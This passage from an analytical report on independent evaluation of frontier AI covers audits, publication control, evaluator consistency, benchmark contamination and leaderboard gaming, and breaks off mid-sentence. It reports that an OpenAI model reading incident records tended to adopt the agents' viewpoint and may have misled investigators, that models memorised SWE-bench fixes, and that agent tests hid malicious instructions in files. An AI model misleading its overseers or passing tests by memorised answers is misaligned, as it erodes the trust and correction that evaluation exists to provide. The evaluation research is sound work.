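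The investigators still depended on OpenAI in other ways. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, because the records were so long. They noticed that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

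OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. OpenAI's feedback also led to edits to structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged that while negotiating the text, it had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

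METR's worry was reasonable, because nobody had forced OpenAI to allow an investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the incident did not trigger a mandatory report under California's law on frontier AI. That law covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The paper calls the six-day inquiry the sole external investigation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged other outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but as its own advisers.

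### Bargaining over the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

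Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over outside evaluators' reports, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and it lets evaluators say so when the cuts are large.

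Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, since a newcomer is more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But it also lets the company decide when an evaluator has earned the right to publish freely, so newcomers would face the strongest pressure to soften unwelcome findings.

The negotiators also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole evaluation organisations, each would depend on a single company. It would also prevent one team from comparing several companies side by side.

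Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It therefore cannot stop METR from calling a model dangerous, but it may be able to remove some of the evidence. According to Reuters' sources, this causes arguments because information that a company regards as a valuable secret is often what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

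Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator include having no stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators. When it announced the deal, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is big enough to survive losing the evaluation contract. But since December 2025 it has also had a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses, which could be worth far more to it than the evaluation.

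### CAISSI and the White House

A government evaluator doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, and legislators can give it a right of access that METR lacks. But politicians in its own government can still press it for a good verdict on an industry they are promoting, or a bad one on a company they dislike.

The US testing centre, CAISSI, has little protection against political interference. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has since also served as acting director. Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more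 influence and money.

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It also reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

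Both men also advise on which models Executive Order 14409 covers, and Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials behind the pause in the centre's public reports. The same people can therefore influence the testing, the decision and what the public learns about both.

None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding. Officials may have exempted July's assessment of GLM-5.2 from the pause because anyone could already download that Chinese model, or because they were happy to publicise a foreign competitor's weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell which, but they could make a better guess if the centre published a list of its completed evaluations, even without the results, because the list would show whether it was withholding only evaluations of American models.

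### What assignment can fix and what publication can fix

The remedies differ in whether they need a central body to assign evaluators, publication, or both.

| Problem | Remedy | Central assignment needed? | Publication needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company picks a lenient evaluator and pays it | Random assignment, payment from a common pool, re-checks | Yes | No, if the regulator sees the results |
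| The company tries several evaluators until one approves | Assignment, or a register of every attempt | Not with a register | Only to the regulator and other evaluators |
| The evaluator fears losing access | A legal right of access | No, but a public authority must enforce it | No |
| The company cuts findings or withdraws silently | A right to publish conclusions, with notice of cuts and withdrawals | No | Yes |
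| A government suppresses or alters findings | Public criteria and reasons, and a second evaluator outside its control | No, and it could make matters worse | Yes |

Publishing evaluators' results is a poor way to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. If each New York garage had to publish its pass rate, drivers who wanted a lenient test would know where to go. Voluntary agreements won't work either, since a developer that accepts a strict evaluator puts itself at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. A third party has to assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat, and collect the money to pay them from all the developers.

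That solution needs a pool of competent evaluators, and few exist for frontier AI. If there were only three or four, a developer could cultivate good relations with all of them. The body that runs the pool would also need protection from the government, which might decide which evaluators were eligible even if it couldn't change their findings. Drawing names by lot from a published list would leave the government less room to do this.

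Undisclosed cuts and withdrawals have a simpler remedy. An evaluator could announce each evaluation when it begins, so the public would notice if no report followed. It could also describe the subject of every redaction and state whether it agreed with the cut. Neither step would require a company to reveal a trade secret, and METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report came close to doing the second.

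## Consistent results and comparable scores

Two honest evaluators with full access to the same model can still give it different scores, because a score depends partly on how the evaluator runs the test. When different evaluators test two systems, a gap between the scores may therefore reflect only a difference between the evaluators. The best argument for a central evaluator is that when one body tests every system in the same way, a gap probably reflects a difference between the systems.

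### How much the set-up changes a score

The set-up matters least on simple tests. One such test, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI found that four common software packages each word its instructions differently and use three different default temperatures between them. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread. Epoch AI's own GPQA Diamond scores for leading models also did not differ significantly from those the developers had reported.

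Tests of AI agents are much more sensitive to how they are run. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands. Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another agent test differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether the evaluator used MiniMax's own interface or a standard one. Companies that host freely downloadable models add further errors, for instance by cutting answers short. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured the effect.

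A shared testing system removes some of this variation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a system that tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs, for about $40,000. It cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and eliminated common programming errors. Surprisingly, making models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases. If a different laboratory had tested each setting, readers could easily have attributed the lower accuracy to differences between the laboratories.

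But a standard set-up can understate what a model can do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that each leaderboard benchmark it studied includes only two scaffolds. According to the company newsletter TinyFish, a researcher submitted a new scaffold to one benchmark, CORE-Bench, for a model already on the leaderboard, and this raised the score so much that the organisers declared the benchmark solved. Epoch therefore recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available products for finding the limits of their abilities. A safety evaluator usually needs to know those limits, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the standard scaffold.

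Scores can also change after the testing is over. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks.

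METR (2026) tested how much its estimates depended on choices like these. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose text was public. Fitting other reasonable curves changed its horizon by a factor of about 1.5. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved. METR had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% by correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure.

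METR considers its choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices. Most of the alternative estimates still fell within its published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction. A central evaluator that used METR's original method for every model would have produced consistent results, but they would all have been affected by the mistake in that method.

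### Consistent scores can be wrong

Suppose several evaluators measure a dangerous skill on a scale of 0 to 100. The methods they share don't fully bring out the skill, so all their scores tend to be 4 points too low. Each evaluator also has its own offset, which is the same for every system it tests. These offsets have a standard deviation of 5 points across evaluators. Repeated runs by the same evaluator vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

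The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a score and the truth. For one evaluator it is 4² + 5² + 2² = 45. Averaging the scores of five evaluators divides the last two terms by five but does not reduce the shared bias, which gives 16 + 29/5, or about 22. Subtracting one system's score from another's cancels the shared bias, and also cancels the evaluator's offset if the same evaluator tests both systems.

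| What the evaluators measure | Who tests | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system's level | One evaluator | 45 | 6.7 |
| One system's level | Average of five evaluators | 21.8 | 4.7 |
| Difference between two systems | The same evaluator | 8 | 2.8 |
| Difference between two systems | A different evaluator for each | 58 | 7.6 |
| Difference between two systems | Five evaluators, each testing both | 1.6 | 1.3 |

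If one system is really 5 points more dangerous than another and errors are normally distributed, a single evaluator that tests both will rank them wrongly about 4% of the time, while two evaluators that test one each will do so about 26% of the time. Europe's system for medical devices has this weakness, because different certifiers approve different products. Five evaluators that all test both systems rank them more accurately than a single evaluator, so central testing is more accurate only when the alternative is to divide the systems among evaluators.

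Several evaluators are more useful when the question is whether a system exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 60 and the system's true level is 66. A score below 60 would be a false pass, which happens about 36% of the time with a single evaluator and about 20% of the time with the average of five. But if the true level is 63, the evaluators' shared bias puts the expected score at 59, below the limit, so averaging raises the chance of a false pass from 57% with one evaluator to 66% with five.

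The case for central testing also weakens if an evaluator's offset differs from system to system. This seems likely, since changing the scaffold affected Kimi K2 Thinking more than GPT-5, and METR's fitting mistake raised the estimates for strong models while lowering them for weak ones. If 9 of the 25 units of variance between evaluators are specific to the system, the mean squared error of a comparison by one evaluator rises from 8 to 26. Repeating the runs can't bring it below 18, because the difference between the two systems' offsets stays the same in every run.

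### What happened when governments tested together

The international network of government AI institutes, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published results from three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, from October to November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the pilot's results. The score on the reading benchmark combines how much of the correct answer the model gave with how much of its answer was correct.

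| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed. They shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how long they let it reason. The reading scores differed because the American team chose to ask the model to reason step by step and to spend extra time improving the instructions, while the others used basic instructions. Debugging could not settle which reading score was right, because that depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the model's ordinary performance or its best.

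If Singapore had been the only evaluator, it would have had a score of 89.9 and no obvious reason to doubt it. Disagreement between evaluators helps them find mistakes, but only if they can see enough of each other's work to explain why their results differ.

The exercise of February 2025 covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two freely downloadable models with questions on subjects such as crime and privacy. An AI judge decided whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the languages checked its decisions. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge had accepted a response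 that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Whether a request was harmful also sometimes depended on the country. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Using the same answer key in every country would have produced consistent scores, but the score for this prompt would have been wrong in Canada.

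*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents carried out in July 2025 by institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Agents had simulated tools for tasks such as sending email or transferring money, and in some tasks the files they had to read contained hidden malicious instructions.

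In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Both rates were higher than the February judge's, though the models and tasks were different. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two models on 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Several settings had less effect than the pilot might suggest. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success overall, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) hardly helped. Raising the temperature made one model worse but barely affected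 the other, so evaluators that use the same temperature for all models may be treating them unequally.

The list of participants overstates how widely the work in these exercises was shared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the exercises. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, so the people best placed to notice failures in Telugu and Hindi had no institute of their own in the exercise.

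### Consistency without a monopoly

To get comparable results without giving all the work to one laboratory, laboratories in other fields start with a shared protocol. Under guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, evaluators should score every model by the same criteria but standardise prompts only when that suits the test's purpose. If they adapt prompts to each model, they should record what they changed and why. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST has drafted a framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Tests that fit an organisation's needs may be more informative to it, but their scores will be harder to compare.

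Evaluators can also test a common reference model. Suppose one laboratory tests system A, another tests system B, and both test the reference model. Each reports how far its system scored above or below the reference model, which cancels the laboratory's own offset. In the worked example, this reduces the mean squared error of the comparison between A and B from 58 to 16, or to about 9 if each laboratory averages ten runs of the reference model.

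This works only if the offset is the same for the reference and the new system, and the reference stays fixed. Developers update and withdraw commercial models, so a downloadable model is a better reference. But the same downloadable model can behave differently on different companies' servers. The software developer Simon Willison has suggested a set of standard checks that hosts or their customers could run to confirm that a model is working properly.

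Proficiency testing checks the laboratories themselves. Medical and food-testing laboratories already take part in it, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run it. The organiser sends every laboratory the same sample without revealing the accepted value. It then commonly calculates

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the accepted value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a *z* beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. For AI, the sample would be a model and a set of tasks. If the organiser of the 2024 pilot had set *X* at 96% and *σ* at 2 points for the mathematics test, Singapore's first result would have had a *z* of about −3, enough to prompt a search for the fault.

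*X* is hard to find because nobody knows the true level of a frontier model's hacking ability. An organiser might use the laboratories' average instead. In the worked example, a laboratory that had avoided the shared bias would then be 4 points above the others. With *σ* at 2, its *z* would be 2, so the laboratory with the right result would be on the edge of a warning. An organiser could avoid this by training a model to have a known weakness and checking which laboratories find it. The organiser would be a central body, but it would grade the evaluators and would not need a monopoly on judging AI systems.

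Open software makes it easier to repeat a test exactly. Singapore's institute uses Moonshot and Britain's uses Inspect, both of which are open-source. METR has released its own platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For many of its tests, Epoch AI publishes the task code and the full record of each run, so outsiders can check its scoring. In February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to use Inspect and common prompts before their cybersecurity tests, which saved time afterwards, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

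Institutes that share tools also share any errors in them. In one of the hacking tasks from July 2025, the agent's instructions were to read a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. They also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Any institute that used the same tasks and environment would have underestimated the models in the same way. Similarly, if all three institutes in the 2024 pilot had copied Singapore's original mathematics set-up, they would probably have agreed on a score near 90%. It may therefore be worth having at least two teams write their own versions of an important test and compare results before settling on common code.

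### NIST's testing platform

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. As in its face recognition programme, NIST tests every system on the same data and plans to publish the results by name. Under the NIST (2026) road map, data providers contribute a private dataset and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same tasks and measures. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and will publish a leaderboard showing each model's score and the uncertainty in that score.

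The programme centralises measurement but lets outsiders propose what to measure, so it need not miss everything NIST would overlook. However, NIST will choose which datasets to accept, and at first it will consider how easy each would be to add as well as how useful it would be. AITE began with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

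So far, AITE does little to establish which AI systems are safe. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety, but the three initial tasks on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The road map sets no pass mark. The design suits comparisons between models, which are what a single laboratory does best. If AITE later informs decisions about thresholds, readers will need to know what its published uncertainty includes. In the worked example, repeated runs at one laboratory would suggest a typical error of 2 points when the true figure was 6.7.

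## Secret questions and training to the test

Private data like those on NIST's new platform guard against contamination, which raises a model's score above what its ability warrants. This argument for secrecy in evaluation has the most evidence behind it, but how much secrecy it justifies depends on how a model was exposed to the test.

### How a model learns the answers

Contamination usually happens by accident:

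1. An evaluator publishes its questions, or builds them from material that is already public.
2. People copy the questions into web pages, papers and software archives, often with the answers.
3. A developer collects text from the web for training. It may filter out exact copies of known tests, but translations, paraphrases and discussions get through.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the text it has seen, including the answers.
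5. When the evaluator later asks the question, the model recalls all or part of the answer. The scoring program cannot tell recall from reasoning.

If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the rest right, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. A model with a true ability of 50% that has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 60%, and an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone that memorisation added ten points.

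A developer can also train to the test on purpose. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on several benchmarks, and the usual filters for copied text did not catch the reworded questions. There is a large grey area between accident and cheating, in which developers train on thousands of problems of the same type as those in a popular test. This improves the model's real ability on such problems, but the score is no longer a good measure of its ability on other kinds of problems.

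Training on the test questions can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. A diagnostic system that has memorised its test cases gets a high score and wrongly passes. If a model has memorised the answers to a test of hacking knowledge, its high score makes it look more dangerous than it is. Tests of safeguards are easy to train for, because a developer can teach a model to refuse the exact requests in the test while it still answers slightly different ones.

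New questions can reveal how much models have overfitted to a public test. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a new set of school mathematics problems to match a popular public one for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

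### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench, a coding test that takes its problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still runs. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model.

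In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
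- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had found hard, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, had earlier estimated. Epoch AI's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

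OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task and the exact code change when given little more than a problem's ID.

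These two defects make each other worse. When a problem's tests require a name that the problem doesn't state, a model that has memorised the original fix supplies the name and passes, while a model that hasn't seen the fix fails. So on the faulty problems, the test partly measures exposure to the answers. If all 82 were impossible without that exposure, no model without it could score above about 84%, and the record at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

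OpenAI sells models that compete with those it probed, but it published the prompts and responses, so others can check its examples. These show that each model had memorised something, but not how many points memorisation added to any model's score.

### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which draws longer tasks from a mix of public and private projects. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in this benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

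The next day, an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random problems from the new test. It reported that many of the hidden tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. One problem's tests came from a version of the program that still contained the bug, so a correct solution would fail. A reader who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting this to the test's owners.

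OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% were broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to cite tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which was also the outsider's main complaint.

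The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that models copied solutions from the projects' records of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An evaluator can prevent this without keeping the test secret. Epoch AI cuts off internet access while a model works on SWE-bench Verified, and deletes all records of changes made after the reported fault.

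The outsider could raise the alarm within a day because the problems were public. Secrecy would have kept the problems out of training data, but it would also have hidden the faulty tests, as it hid FrontierMath's errors. OpenAI now wants tests that experts write privately from scratch, which would deal with contamination, but somebody independent would still have to check the questions.

### Why sealed tests wear out

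An evaluator that keeps its questions secret still reveals information each time it reports a score. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all with a true score of 50%, and the secret test has 1,000 questions. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 27 scores is, on average, two standard deviations above the true value, so a developer that releases the "best" variant gains about 3 points by luck. On a test of 100 questions, it would gain about 10. A developer that wanted to look harmless on a 1,000-question test of dangerous abilities could choose the lowest-scoring variant instead and appear about 3 points less capable.

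The leak grows if the developer uses each score to plan its next attempt. For example, anyone might be allowed to submit answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and has never seen the questions could submit 200 random sheets and keep the hundred or so that score above 50%. If they then answer each question the way most of those sheets did, the new sheet will score about 60%.

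Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a defence for public competitions. Under their rule, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The entrant would then learn almost nothing from most of the 200 random sheets.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, studied what happens when researchers repeatedly consult the same sealed data. They simulated an analyst looking for patterns in random labels. After the analyst used the sealed data to choose among thousands of variables, the apparent accuracy was above 60%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Their remedy compares the result on the analyst's own data with the result on the sealed data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst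 gets the sealed result with random noise added. The sealed data then stay reliable for many more queries.

In practice, reuse may do less harm than these constructions suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one hidden test set, and a second, used only once, decided the winner. The two sets gave similar scores in most competitions. Most entrants were trying to build good models, though, and a company whose product launch depends on the result has more reason to exploit the feedback.

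Sealed questions can also leak when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check. The evaluator could prevent this by running the model on its own computers, as NIST does with face recognition software, but few frontier developers would hand over a model's weights.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena shows how selection works on a real leaderboard. Visitors type in any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Visitors write new requests every day, so no developer can memorise the test.

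*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some developers could enter many unnamed variants and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 on the site in the period before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Developers of closed models also collected far more of the users' requests. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%.

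Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the live site under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two versions of another model that they had found about equally good in their own tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

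The site's operators published a rebuttal, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. By their calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. On the question of training on Arena data, they did not accept ArenaHard results as evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

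Both sides are right about the identical models. The gap between their scores was ordinary noise, and a developer exploits such noise when it picks the best of many scores. The margins of error in that experiment imply that the best of 27 identical entries would start about 21 points too high. Fresh votes remove this luck, as the operators say, but not the advantage of a variant that really does suit the Arena's voters better. The operators think it is good to help developers find such variants. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, because a model can please these voters without being better.

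The estimate of the total effect is shakier. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators object that any such figure depends on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. They did not accept the main recommendation, that the score of every model a developer enters should stay public. In an earlier statement, they had stressed that they publish only the score of the released model. Willison found that statement disappointing because it did not address the incentive to enter dozens of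 models and quietly withdraw the ones that are not released.

### When to announce what you will test

Training to the test is not always bad. If a regulator announces that it will check whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and developers respond by making their models refuse such requests, the announcement has achieved its purpose.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when to announce a test and when to keep it secret. The model begins with police who can watch only some of the roads. If drivers know which roads are watched, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they slow down either everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the average risk of a fine outweighs the benefit of speeding.

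Suppose an AI system has 100 possible hazards. Removing each one costs the developer 1 unit, and the evaluator can afford to test for 10. The developer pays a penalty for each hazard the evaluator finds.

| Penalty per hazard found | Hazards fixed if the developer knows which 10 | Hazards fixed if the choice is secret and random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 10 | 0 |
| 20 units | 10 | 100 |

If the evaluator keeps its choice of hazards to test secret, each hazard has a 10% chance of being tested, so leaving it in place costs the developer a tenth of the penalty on average. The developer will fix the hazards if that is more than the cost of repair, which here means a penalty above 10 units. Below that, the developer fixes nothing, and the evaluator does better to announce the test and get ten hazards fixed. Lazear concludes that secrecy suits cases where monitoring is plentiful or fines are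 heavy, and that announcement suits cases where monitoring is scarce or compliance is expensive.

Real developers face different costs for different hazards, and some would fix a serious one without any penalty. The model is still useful because it shows that the value of secret questions depends partly on whether results are public. Under a voluntary scheme such as the American one, much of the penalty for a poor result would have to come from customers, investors and the public, who can react only if they hear about it. An evaluator that hides both its questions and its results therefore weakens the incentive that makes secret questions worthwhile.

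### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

American bank regulators have argued over this trade-off for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual test that estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It feeds the recession scenario and the bank's own data into 21 linked models. The bigger the projected fall in a bank's capital, the more capital the bank must hold in normal times. The Federal Reserve used to publish the scenario, the results and an outline of the models, but not all of their equations.

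In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models, and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025) argues that openness would make the regulator accountable, let academics and banks improve the models, help banks plan, and give investors a better idea of each bank's risks. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, also complained of unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, added that openness would build confidence in the fairness of the test.

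Michael Barr, another member of the board, voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, sets out how banks might respond:

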